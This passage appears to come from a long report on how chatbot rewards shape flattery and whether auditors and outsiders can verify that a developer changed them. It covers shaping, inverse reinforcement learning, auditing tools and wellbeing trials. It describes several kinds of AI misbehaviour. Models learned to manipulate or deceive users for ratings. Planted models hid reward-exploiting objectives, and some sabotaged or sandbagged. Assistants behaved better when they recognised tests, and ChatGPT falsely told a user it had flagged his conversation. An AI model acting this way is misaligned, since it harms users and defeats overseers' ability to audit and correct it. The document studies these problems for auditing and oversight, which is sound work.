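The first "probably just busy" gets almost no penalty, as it should, and the third gets a larger one because the pattern has become clearer. The candid answer gets credit immediately instead of sharing a single score with the other three replies.

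The credits add up to 0.50, the actual outcome (1) minus the opening forecast (0.50). The forecasts in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The opening forecast depends only on what the user wrote before the assistant answered, so it lowers the total by the same amount for every conversation that could follow. In the formula for the best policy, this constant is absorbed into Z(x). Shaping therefore speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

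This holds even if the forecasts are wrong, as long as the real outcome arrives at the end and corrects them. It no longer holds if the developer saves money by dropping the follow-up and treating the last forecast as the outcome. The model could then earn reward by steering conversations towards whatever the value model associates with good outcomes. Anderson and colleagues say that shaping helps assign credit but does not help choose the goal. If "seeing the situation clearly" is the wrong thing to want for her, shaping will only make the model learn that wrong goal faster.

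### Training on feedback and on hindsight

Scoring a conversation too early can reward a model for manipulating the user. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on immediate feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and treated the others properly, so tests on typical users would have missed the behaviour.

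The researchers also tried adding safety data and using another language model to screen out harmful answers during training. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The models were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, so the study mainly shows what this kind of reward can teach. It is relevant to wellbeing rewards because a score that a vulnerable person gives a month later is still feedback that an assistant can influence.

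*RLHS* (Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, 2025) has evaluators rate an assistant's advice after seeing a simulated outcome of following it. Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating depends on the user's guess about how things will turn out, and that the assistant can make this guess more optimistic without improving the result. For instance, a shopping assistant can please a customer by implying that a product has a feature it lacks. The simulation could show the customer buying the product and finding out what it does.

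Training on these hindsight ratings produced less misleading assistants than training on immediate ones, with two training algorithms. In a study with real people, the hindsight-trained assistant was also better at helping users reach their goals, and they were more satisfied with it. This is encouraging for the optimists, because changing when the reward is given changed behaviour more broadly, and the developer didn't have to wait weeks for real outcomes.

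Shopping is a favourable case, however, because the customer's goal is clear and the product either has the feature or doesn't. A language model can simulate fairly well how the customer finds this out. Simulating how a particular marriage looks a year after one partner followed the assistant's advice would be much harder, and any bias in the simulation would become part of the reward.

### How a wellbeing score could be gamed

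Asking users to judge an outcome in hindsight also helps less if the assistant has changed how they see it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right. If asked a month later, many might have reported little regret because the flattery had persuaded them.

Suppose 30% of users make a poor decision after candid advice, and 80% of them come to recognise it, so 24% of all users report regret. After flattering advice, 45% make a poor decision but only 40% of them recognise it, so 18% of all users report regret. A reward for low regret would favour the flattering assistant, even though it led to 50% more poor decisions. These figures are invented, but the experiments on conflict give a reason to expect an error in this direction.

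Attachment causes a similar problem. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder at losing their assistant also wanted more AI companionship in future, and suggest that assistants may partly create this later demand. A question such as "Is your life better with this assistant?" could then measure how attached people have become. A question about loneliness could be distorted in the opposite direction, because an assistant could lower reported loneliness by becoming the user's main company.

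One defence is to measure outcomes that the assistant can't improve just by changing the user's opinion. For example, it is harder for the assistant to influence whether two friends are speaking again than how justified one of them feels. Records of completed courses or repaid debts are harder still to influence, but they cover only part of what people want from life, and using them would require even more private data.

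Anderson and colleagues also propose keeping several targets separate, including truthfulness, support and the user's agency, and setting firm limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation. In the reassurance example, enough approval could outweigh any loss of clarity if the two were simply added together. But if the developer caps the share of answers that agree without justification, extra approval can't make up for exceeding the cap, at least where the grader detects the agreement.

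A developer could also keep some outcome measures out of training and use them only to check the result. Suppose it trained an assistant to lower reported regret, and reported regret fell. If paid volunteers in a separate trial resolved no more of their quarrels than before and were no happier with their friends, the assistant would probably have learned to influence what people say about their decisions.

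## Whether an auditor can recover the objective from the model

An auditor who doubts a company's account of its reward could try to infer the reward from the finished model's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If this worked on ChatGPT, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had stopped rewarding flattery.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward uncertain

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is always too large to be useful on its own. It even includes a reward of zero for everything, under which every policy does equally well.

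The penalty for moving away from a reference model rules out that example, because a model with nothing to gain would stay at the reference. Some ambiguity remains, however. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that under a similar penalty even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't settle the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the remaining candidates as a formula. If s is the conversation so far, a the assistant's answer and s′ the conversation after the user's reply, then π is the best policy for every reward of the form

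r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ · E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here t counts the turns, γ is the discount on later rewards, and ν can be any function that is zero at the end. The formula applies to training that encourages varied answers instead of closeness to a reference model, but the ν terms have the same form as the potential-based shaping described earlier. In the example of the woman who asks for reassurance every week, an auditor therefore couldn't tell from the finished model whether the developer had scored each answer by a changing forecast or had given a single score at the follow-up.

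That uncertainty is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity matters only if the candidate rewards lead to different results when used for their intended purpose. Any of the candidates can be used to predict how often today's model flatters.

An auditor who wants to know whether a company rewards engagement has a harder problem. Suppose 60% of users write back after an answer that ends with a question, and 40% after one that doesn't. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for every reply, the two endings earn 0.6 and 0.4 on average. The developer could instead give those amounts directly, whether or not the user replies. Only the first reward measures engagement, but both have the same best policy, because training depends on the average reward an answer earns. Skalse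 and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. The two rewards would lead to different models only if users changed their habits and the developer trained again.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that one can identify a reward, up to a constant, from policies trained on it under sufficiently different conditions. An auditor could use this result only if the developer agreed to repeat the model's training under different conditions, for instance with users who respond differently.

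### From probabilities back to rewards

The calculation is simpler for a single answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. They wanted to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model, but an auditor can use the same algebra. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two answers to that prompt:

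r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)) − log(π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))]

The reward gap is β times the change in the log odds of the two answers. In the business-plan example, β was 0.2 and the reference model was equally likely to give either answer. The model trained on the main signal alone was candid 88% of the time, so its log odds were log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 and the gap was 0.2 × 2 = +0.4. With the thumbs-up signal at full weight, the model was candid 27% of the time, so its log odds were about −1 and the gap was −0.2. Both gaps match the rewards used to build the example.

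They match because the calculation used the correct β and the correct reference model, and because training had reached its optimum. An auditor may not know any of this. The table shows three developers whose models are all candid 73% of the time.

| What the developer did | True reward gap | β | Candid answers in the reference model | Candid answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the thumbs-up signal to one-third weight | +0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 73% |
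| Removed the thumbs-up signal and doubled β | +0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 73% |
| Removed the thumbs-up signal and retrained the flattering model | +0.4 | 0.2 | 27% | 73% |

An auditor who assumed a β of 0.2 and a 50/50 reference model would calculate a gap of +0.2 in all three cases, even though two of the three developers have stopped rewarding approval. A fourth developer could also reach 73% by removing the approval signal and ending training early.

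If only β is unknown, the auditor still learns which answer has the higher reward and how the reward gaps on different prompts compare. But each gap is a total across signals, so a gap of −0.2 could come from a main signal of +0.4 and a thumbs-up signal of −0.6, or from a single signal that scores agreement slightly higher.

The calculation also produces a reward for any pair of models, even if the training used no reward and only taught the model to imitate examples. It measures how training changed the model's preferences between answers. The auditor needs other evidence to determine whether a reward caused the change.

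### Estimating a reward from many answers

An auditor can learn little about a general criterion from the gap for one pair of answers, so researchers have tried to fit one reward to many pairs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this for models trained to avoid toxic language. The recovered reward agreed closely with human judgments, but the paper also reports that different rewards could fit the same behaviour.

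In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that uncertainty. They trained open models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. For each prompt, they took one continuation from the model before training and one from the model after it. They turned each text into a list of numbers from the model's internal representation and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. They then estimated a probability distribution over the possible weights rather than a single set. This distribution narrows as the evidence rules out more of the possibilities.

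They added the evidence in five rounds and then trained the original model on the estimated reward. With the first round's estimate, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off mid-sentence. With estimates from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. Training on the estimate is a demanding test because a reward that fits old answers well can still fail when a model trains on it.

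Toxicity is an easier case because individual words often reveal it. When Bou and colleagues repeated the exercise for helpfulness, the estimated reward picked out the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. More evidence narrows the estimate only among the rewards the method can represent. A weighted sum of features of the answer can't represent "agrees with the user when the user is wrong", because that depends on what the user wrote. The continuations were also only about 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for the kinds of flattery that matter in ChatGPT.

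### Turning a reward into plain language

Obj-Disco, which Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, requires much more access. It uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, and the reward score of each answer those copies give. Its output is a short weighted list of objectives in plain language. It builds the list one objective at a time:

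1. It has every checkpoint answer a sample of prompts, and finds the prompts where the current list predicts the reward scores worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to those prompts changed during training and proposes descriptions of the trend, such as longer answers.
3. A judge model scores the answers on each proposed objective, and Obj-Disco selects the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
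4. Several judge models check that the description is clear enough for them to reproduce the scores. Obj-Disco also checks that the average score follows a simple curve over the course of training.
5. If the objective passes, Obj-Disco adds it to the list and returns to the first step, until the list reaches the length the user asked for.

In the main result, Obj-Disco captured more than 90% of "reward behavior" in tests with open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the discovered objectives, scored its answers with the original reward, and divided its average score by that of the model trained on the original reward. A result of 90% therefore means that the new model earned 90% as much reward, not that the discovered objectives included 90% of what the reward favours.

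The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose the original model averages 2.0 and the new one 1.5, so the ratio is 75%. Adding 10 to every score would leave the best policy unchanged, but the ratio would become 11.5 / 12, or 96%.

In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a model with an open reward model meant to promote helpfulness, then ran Obj-Disco 34 times. It listed a misaligned objective in 58.8% of the runs. In one run it gave a weight of 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", compared with 0.35 for specific and clear advice and 0.27 for length. A list without the objectionable item could still have accounted for nearly all the reward, so a high overall score is weak evidence that nothing harmful is missing.

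A language model simply asked to list the objectives from a sample of answers found no misaligned objective in any run. The full method found the problem in three of four trials, and a version limited to the starting and final models found it in one. The intermediate checkpoints therefore seem to help, though the comparison was tiny. The lists can be hard to use. People shown example answers chosen to illustrate an objective identified it from four options 39.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

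Obj-Disco needs the reward's scores from the beginning, so it doesn't recover a secret reward from a finished model. It would be useful to a developer or in-house auditor who has the reward but doesn't know what it encourages. OpenAI did a narrow version of this when it checked whether the Nerdy reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins, but by then its staff already suspected the word. Obj-Disco is meant to find words or tendencies that nobody has thought to look for.

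### A game of finding a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to discover it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four human teams investigated the model, which had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models while concealing that it did so.

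The researchers had taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes with chocolate even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. The model learned to give answers that such reward models would supposedly like. This made it an artificial example of a model that really does aim at reward, which Turner's essay warns people not to take for granted. The researchers then trained it to hide the objective. The result resembles an assistant with an output patch, since its answers to direct questions had changed but the tendency remained.

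The teams used both prompting and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all the teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of researchers' time. Auditing a company's own assistant could be harder still, because these teams knew there was something to find and an auditor might not.

In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues released a copy of the model, built on the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, so that anyone could test auditing methods on it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that the copy withstood attempts to expose it through conversation alone, and that its behaviour generalised in a way that suggested it had adopted the objective rather than memorised particular answers.

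### Comparing two models' token scores

Questioning a model one conversation at a time is slow when nobody knows what to ask. Model diffing avoids some of that work by comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed. Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, needs only the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens. These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the method calculates

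Δ_v(x) = logit_tuned,v(x) − logit_base,v(x)

A positive value means that fine-tuning raised the token's score. Much as in the inversion above, multiplying the difference by β gives the implied reward for choosing that token, apart from a term that is the same for every token at that point in the text. The auditor can therefore rank the tokens by implied reward without knowing β.

Diff Mining runs both models over ordinary text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and it counts how often each token appears in the lists. The texts don't have to be about the hidden subject, because fine-tuning often raises the scores of related words slightly almost everywhere.

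Kocher and colleagues applied this to the replicated auditing-game model. "AI" ranked first, appearing at about 60% of positions, which fits an objective concerned with AI reward models. "Chocolate" appeared at 12.5%. Programming languages and chemical elements, also subjects of the false claims, ranked lower. One pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, although the model had been trained to conceal them.

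It missed most of the others, and whether it found some of them depended on the choice of text. Reward models rate Spanish answers more highly when they contain a colour word, but colours became prominent only when the researchers used multilingual text. Another bias, about expressing probabilities as odds, surfaced when they used school mathematics problems. An auditor therefore has to guess which texts might bring out a habit, just as someone questioning the model has to guess what to ask.

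The tokens also reveal the subject of a bias more readily than the tendency itself. One of the false claims is that reward models prefer answers that reassure people that maths can be difficult. Diff Mining surfaced "math" but nothing about reassurance. Kocher and colleagues could match the token to the claim because they had the list of biases, but a real auditor would have seen "math" among numbers, chemical elements and common words such as "for" and "to".

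Flattery has a less distinctive vocabulary than goblins or chocolate, but it may still leave some trace. When Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the leading tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", so the method can detect a style as well as a topic. To look for a reduction in flattery, an auditor would reverse the subtraction to list the tokens that became less likely, and would replace the random web pages with conversations in which people show off their work.

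A related technique, logit diff amplification, adds a multiple of the difference back as the model writes. This makes rare behaviours common enough to read in full answers, which might be better for detecting flattery than a list of tokens. If the multiple is too large, though, the text stops making sense.

The choice of comparison model matters as much here as in the inversion. In the auditing-game test, the base model had never learned the hidden objective. If an auditor instead compared ChatGPT just before and just after a repair, the comparison would show only what the repair changed, because anything it left alone would be in both versions. To find what the repair left in place, the auditor would need a version from before the model learned to flatter. Since supervised training can add flattery, that may mean going back to the base model.

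### Whether more access always helps

Newer tests measure how often auditors find traits that researchers have planted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models don't disclose when asked. The researchers instilled each of 14 behaviours, including sycophantic deference to users, in two ways and with two levels of training against disclosure. They also built an agent that questions a model over many turns, with a choice of tools, and then guesses the hidden behaviour.

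*AuditBench* found that the agent did best with tools that organised its questioning but used only the model's answers. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't in itself give an automated auditor an advantage, at least with present tools. This is consistent with Diff Mining, where Kocher and colleagues gave an agent the models and the list of tokens, and the list improved its guesses about a model trained on false facts about baking. Internal evidence seems most useful when it helps the auditor choose what to ask next.

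Auditing is much harder when a model conceals its objective. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage, and did not flag two harmless ones. In a separate game, auditors looking for models that deliberately underperformed on some tasks classified one model in five correctly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel had intermediate success, uncovering seven of ten planted behaviours.

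An ordinary assistant probably isn't concealing its flattery the way the auditing-game model concealed its objective. But a sycophancy penalty that leaves subtle flattery behind could also make the flattery harder for an auditor to detect, even if no one intended that.

### Telling a revised reward from a patch

The business-plan example suggests how an auditor could use these methods on a real repair. In the flattering model, the gap between candid and agreeable answers is −0.2 on every subject. If the developer adds the sycophancy penalty to the reward and retrains from the original reference model, the gap becomes +0.3 on every subject. If the developer only fine-tunes the flattering model on candid answers about business plans, the gap might rise to +0.3 for business plans but stay at −0.2 for novels and marriages. Testing subjects that the developer never mentioned would distinguish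 the two repairs.

Where flattery is common, an auditor could do this from answers alone by counting the flattering ones. Finding an answer that appears once in 10,000 conversations would take tens of thousands of samples, but token scores give the probability of any answer the auditor writes out.

But a developer could also achieve +0.3 everywhere by training the model to imitate candid answers on a wide range of subjects, without reducing the weight of approval in the reward. This repair would be general, but the next round of reinforcement learning could undo it. To rule this out, the auditor needs the reward model or the training records. Obj-Disco could then describe the old and new rewards, preferably more than once. If Obj-Disco detected a reward for flattery as often as it detected the misaligned objective in the case study, three independent runs would all miss the flattery reward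 about 7% of the time.

None of these methods would reveal the selection criterion. In the earlier example of five candidates, an auditor could find that candidate E flattered a little more than expected, but its weights would not record why the company chose it.

| Method | Least access it needs | Could it tell a revised reward from a patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning by an auditing agent | Answers only | It could show whether the repair reaches other subjects, but not what caused it |
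| Inverting the formula | Token scores from the model and its reference; β for the size of the gaps | As above, and for rare answers too |
| Diff Mining | Token scores from two versions with the same set of tokens | It could suggest where to look |
| Reward estimation by Bou and colleagues | Answers from two versions and a model to turn them into features; weights for the retraining check | Only if the estimated reward can express the criterion |
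| Interpretability tools | Weights | They could suggest where to look |
| Obj-Disco | Checkpoints and the reward model's scores | Yes, if the auditor can run it on both the old and the new reward, though it can miss objectives with little weight |

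## Whether outsiders can confirm a change

Most people who doubt a company's claim about its assistant have neither the weights nor the reward model. They can send messages to test how the assistant behaves, track whether its users are better off, and try to obtain the company's records. Only the records can show what the company rewarded and why it released one version rather than another.

Outsiders can't confirm a change by asking the assistant. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. An assistant could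 just as easily invent an account of its own reward.

### Testing successive releases

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o. It used an unusually long conversation, in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, over 116 turns with an early GPT-5 model. The researchers then gave this history to five models as if each had written the assistant's side, and added a test message, such as one in which Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication. Each model answered 12 such messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. It answered four more with the full history only.

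Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and four protective ones, such as directing Lee to outside help. GPT-4o averaged 1.51 for risk and 0.37 for safety, while GPT-5.2 averaged 0.12 for risk and 2.35 for safety. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2's risk score fell slightly and its safety score rose.

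That second result counts against the idea that OpenAI had only taught GPT-5.2 to recognise alarming messages. A model trained that narrowly would probably have done worse as the delusional conversation grew longer. The models also ran through an API with no system prompt, so ChatGPT's system prompt can't explain the difference, which probably comes mostly from the weights. But OpenAI could have changed the weights by revising a general reward or by training on many examples of delusional users, and the scores would look the same either way.

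The study used one storyline and, with few exceptions, one answer per combination. It tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, not the flattering version from April 2025. Nicholls and colleagues also scored praise of the user separately and found that it didn't consistently rise and fall with risk, so their result is weak evidence about flattery in general.

Transluce tested far more models, and in August 2026 it published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini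 2.5.

The same simulated users talked to every model, so differences between releases can't come from a change in who was using them. Transluce also compared the API with the consumer apps. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer, which again suggests that most of the improvement is in the models.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface and found differences between the API and chat results. Nobody can now repeat this comparison for the old models, which are available only through the API. An outsider's API test of GPT-4o is therefore good evidence about its weights but weaker evidence about what ChatGPT users saw in 2025.

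OpenAI's own scores for long simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 86% to roughly 99%, but the Digital Trends summary doesn't give sample sizes. In its safety report on the August 2026 update, OpenAI describes a test of this kind. A simulated user, designed to be difficult, responds to the model's messages, and OpenAI measures the share of those messages that comply with policy.

A per-message compliance score can mislead readers about whole conversations. If failures were independent, raising compliance from 86% to 99% would raise the share of 20-answer conversations with no violation from 5% (0.86²⁰) to 82%. That gain is larger than the 13-point rise in the score, but almost one difficult conversation in five would still contain a violation. Real failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so a smaller share of conversations would be affected.

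Outsiders should be careful about joining such scores into a series. According to the August report, scores from different reports are generally not comparable because OpenAI's policies, graders and test conversations change over time. Within that report, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers in its online tests. A single comparison between an old model and a new one would have missed that setback.

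### What a better score leaves open

The pattern of scores can sometimes suggest what kind of change a developer made. OpenAI scored the versions of GPT-5 from before and after its October 2025 update on distress. The test used deliberately difficult conversations, and the best possible score was 1.

| Subject of the test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
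| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Non-violent illegal activity | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The gains were largest on the subjects OpenAI had set out to improve. The August version also had plenty of room to improve on harassment, but it gained only five points there. Training on examples about distress would produce this pattern, but so might a reward for user wellbeing, since that has little bearing on harassment. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have needed to score a behaviour the update didn't target but a wellbeing reward should affect, such as praising a weak manuscript.

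Human reviewers may also see less improvement than automated graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that outside experts reviewed over 1,800 answers and found 39–52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On the automated mental-health test, failures fell by about 90% between the August and October versions. These results don't contradict each other, because they compare different models, but the automated figure is not equivalent to a clinician's assessment.

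A score can also rise because of software around the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that a separate model writes about worrying things a user said earlier. ChatGPT receives these notes when a later conversation seems dangerous. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses in tests that spanned several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use such context, so the figures reflect changes both to the weights and to the software around them. An outsider who saw only the better answers could mistake the effect of the notes for a new objective.

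Some recent results look more like an added habit than a new aim. Transluce found that newer models would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the details suggested the user was in danger. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may urge a user to seek support but still supply the requested material in the same answer. One rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* noted that GPT-5 had "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* found that crisis detection improved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini while the safety of the models' advice declined. If OpenAI had successfully trained for users' wellbeing in general, both should have improved.

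Other results point to a broader change. *DelusionEval* includes three measures of how a chatbot presents its relationship with the user, where lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 13.4, 50.0 and 42.1, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.9, 21.1 and 10.2. These behaviours are relevant to engagement as well as delusion. However, OpenAI had made emotional reliance a separate target by October 2025, so its training had addressed this subject too.

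Because people have died, independent testers have focused on suicide, psychosis and attachment, and developers have focused their repairs on the same subjects. As a result, there is the least evidence about ordinary flattery in conversations about essays, career plans and quarrels. Tests of that flattery would best distinguish a revised objective from a patch, because no company has announced a campaign to fix it.

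### Long conversations and recognisable tests

The length of the test conversation also matters. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that when the company Mpathic tested six major models, they mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation.

Even the 116 turns used by Nicholls and colleagues are few compared with the worst real cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people, an average of about 20,000 each. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%. That was too little data to compare the two models, but GPT-5, the newer one, still showed sycophancy and delusions despite its better scores in simulations. The logs can't show how common such conversations are, because they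 come from people whose chats had gone wrong.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that someone seemed to be testing it. Suppose an assistant flatters users in 20% of its answers, and the developer replaces it with one that recognises 60% of test conversations. The new assistant flatters in 5% of its answers when it recognises a test and in 20% otherwise. Testers would measure 11% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%) and report that flattery had nearly halved, but real users would still get it in 20% of answers.

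Simulations can also err in the other direction. In OpenAI's August result, the new model looked worse in simulations than it did with real users. Making tests resemble real use is the remedy for both errors. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats for this purpose, though not the chats themselves. Testers could also have each new model continue conversations donated by users, such as Brooks's, from the same point.

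Transluce has released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules, so others can check its work. But developers can also train on this material, deliberately or not, which means an outsider who wants to repeat the test on next year's models needs some conversations that no developer has seen.

### A trial with real users

The user trials described earlier showed that better answers don't necessarily improve users' lives. To confirm that a new version serves people better, outsiders would need to randomly assign users to the old or new version, without telling them which one they had, and follow them for weeks.

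For an average difference of d standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people per version. Detecting 0.1, half the difference considered earlier, takes about 1,570 people instead of about 400. If a quarter of participants drop out, the trial has to recruit around 2,100 per version, or 4,200 in total.

Serious harm to a minority takes far more people to detect. If a problem affects a share p₁ of users with the old version and p₂ with the new one, the number per version is about

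n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

OpenAI estimated a 0.15% rate of heightened emotional attachment among users. If a new version halved that rate, outside researchers would need about 31,000 people per version to detect the drop. They would need only about 900 per version if they recruited heavy users with a 5% rate, but the result would then apply only to similar users.

A trial probably needs to last at least four weeks to be useful. The month-long trial of warm and formal assistants was long enough to catch changes in how much people liked them, but not any change in general wellbeing that may have occurred. *Position* describes families' accounts of weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and rarely of a single catastrophic answer. A trial that surveyed people at the start, after four weeks and after twelve weeks might catch both the early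 change in liking and the later change in habits.

Giving someone an assistant that researchers believe is harmful is hard to justify. The company could avoid most of this problem with a staggered release, choosing at random who gets the new version now and who gets it three months later, so nobody gets a worse assistant than they already had. OpenAI could run this through its existing A/B tests, but an outside team would need to control the random assignment and the surveys, and to register in advance which outcomes would count as success.

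Researchers could run a smaller trial without the company's help by using the API to run both models in their own interface. This would compare the models without ChatGPT's memory, prompts and reminders. Either kind of trial could show that users were better off, which is what matters to many people, but not why, because a good enough set of patches might help users as much as a new objective.

### What the company's records would show

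Outsiders who want to know the criterion itself need documents from before and after the claimed change.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Reward signals, their weights and the graders' instructions | Whether approval or further messages earned reward, and how much |
| Starting model and sources of the example answers | Whether the developer trained the new version on the old one's habits |
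| Release metrics and thresholds, with results for rejected candidates | What a version had to achieve to reach the public |
| Messages and minutes about disputed releases | What the company gave up when its measures disagreed |

Outsiders can learn most about a company's priorities from releases where one candidate is better for wellbeing and another is better for return visits. If one candidate is better for both, the company will release it whichever measure it cares about more, so the choice is not evidence of its priorities. Suppose a company that puts wellbeing first would choose the candidate that is better for wellbeing in 90% of conflicts, and one that puts return visits first would do so in 20%. One such choice then multiplies the odds that the company puts wellbeing first by 4.5. Three multiply them by about 91, if the decisions were made independently.

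When goals conflict, a company's choice of which candidate to release also shows how much of one goal it will give up for the other, which a published principle about putting users first doesn't specify. In the earlier example of five candidates, D's return rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than E's, and its share of flattering answers was two points lower. Releasing D would show that the company will give up at least 0.2 points of return rate for each point of flattery avoided, while releasing E would show that it won't give up that much.

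The evidence from OpenAI's known decisions is mixed. It released the April 2025 model despite its testers' unease, but kept GPT-5 as the default despite users' complaints. Most of the detail about the pressure behind these decisions comes from interviews with staff. If a company chose which conflicts to publish, it could easily pick the flattering ones, so an auditor would need the full list of candidate releases, including those the company abandoned.

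Outsiders get some documents through leaks. The Decoder mentions a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 in connection with the company's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. Outsiders can learn a product aim from such a paper, but not whether anyone turned that aim into a reward. Facebook's internal documents were more useful because they included the points its ranking gave to comments and reactions, and the reasons for resisting a fix.

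Users also hold records. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks reported severe psychological harm, OpenAI's support team first explained how to change what ChatGPT called him, and later encouraged him to give problematic answers a thumbs-down. Outsiders can't tell from his files whether OpenAI was running those tools on his chats at the time, or whether anyone who worked on the model saw his complaint. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) blames the gap in public knowledge largely on the companies' "intentional opacity". The companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this material private, including user confidentiality, but those reasons apply much less to a list of reward weights.

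### What laws, courts and auditors can reach

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to supply information about chatbots that act as companions. It can study an industry this way without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. These questions come close to asking about the selection criterion, and full answers would probably have to discuss release metrics, but the commission's public summary doesn't mention reward signals. The commission must also protect trade secrets, so it may learn much more than it can publish.

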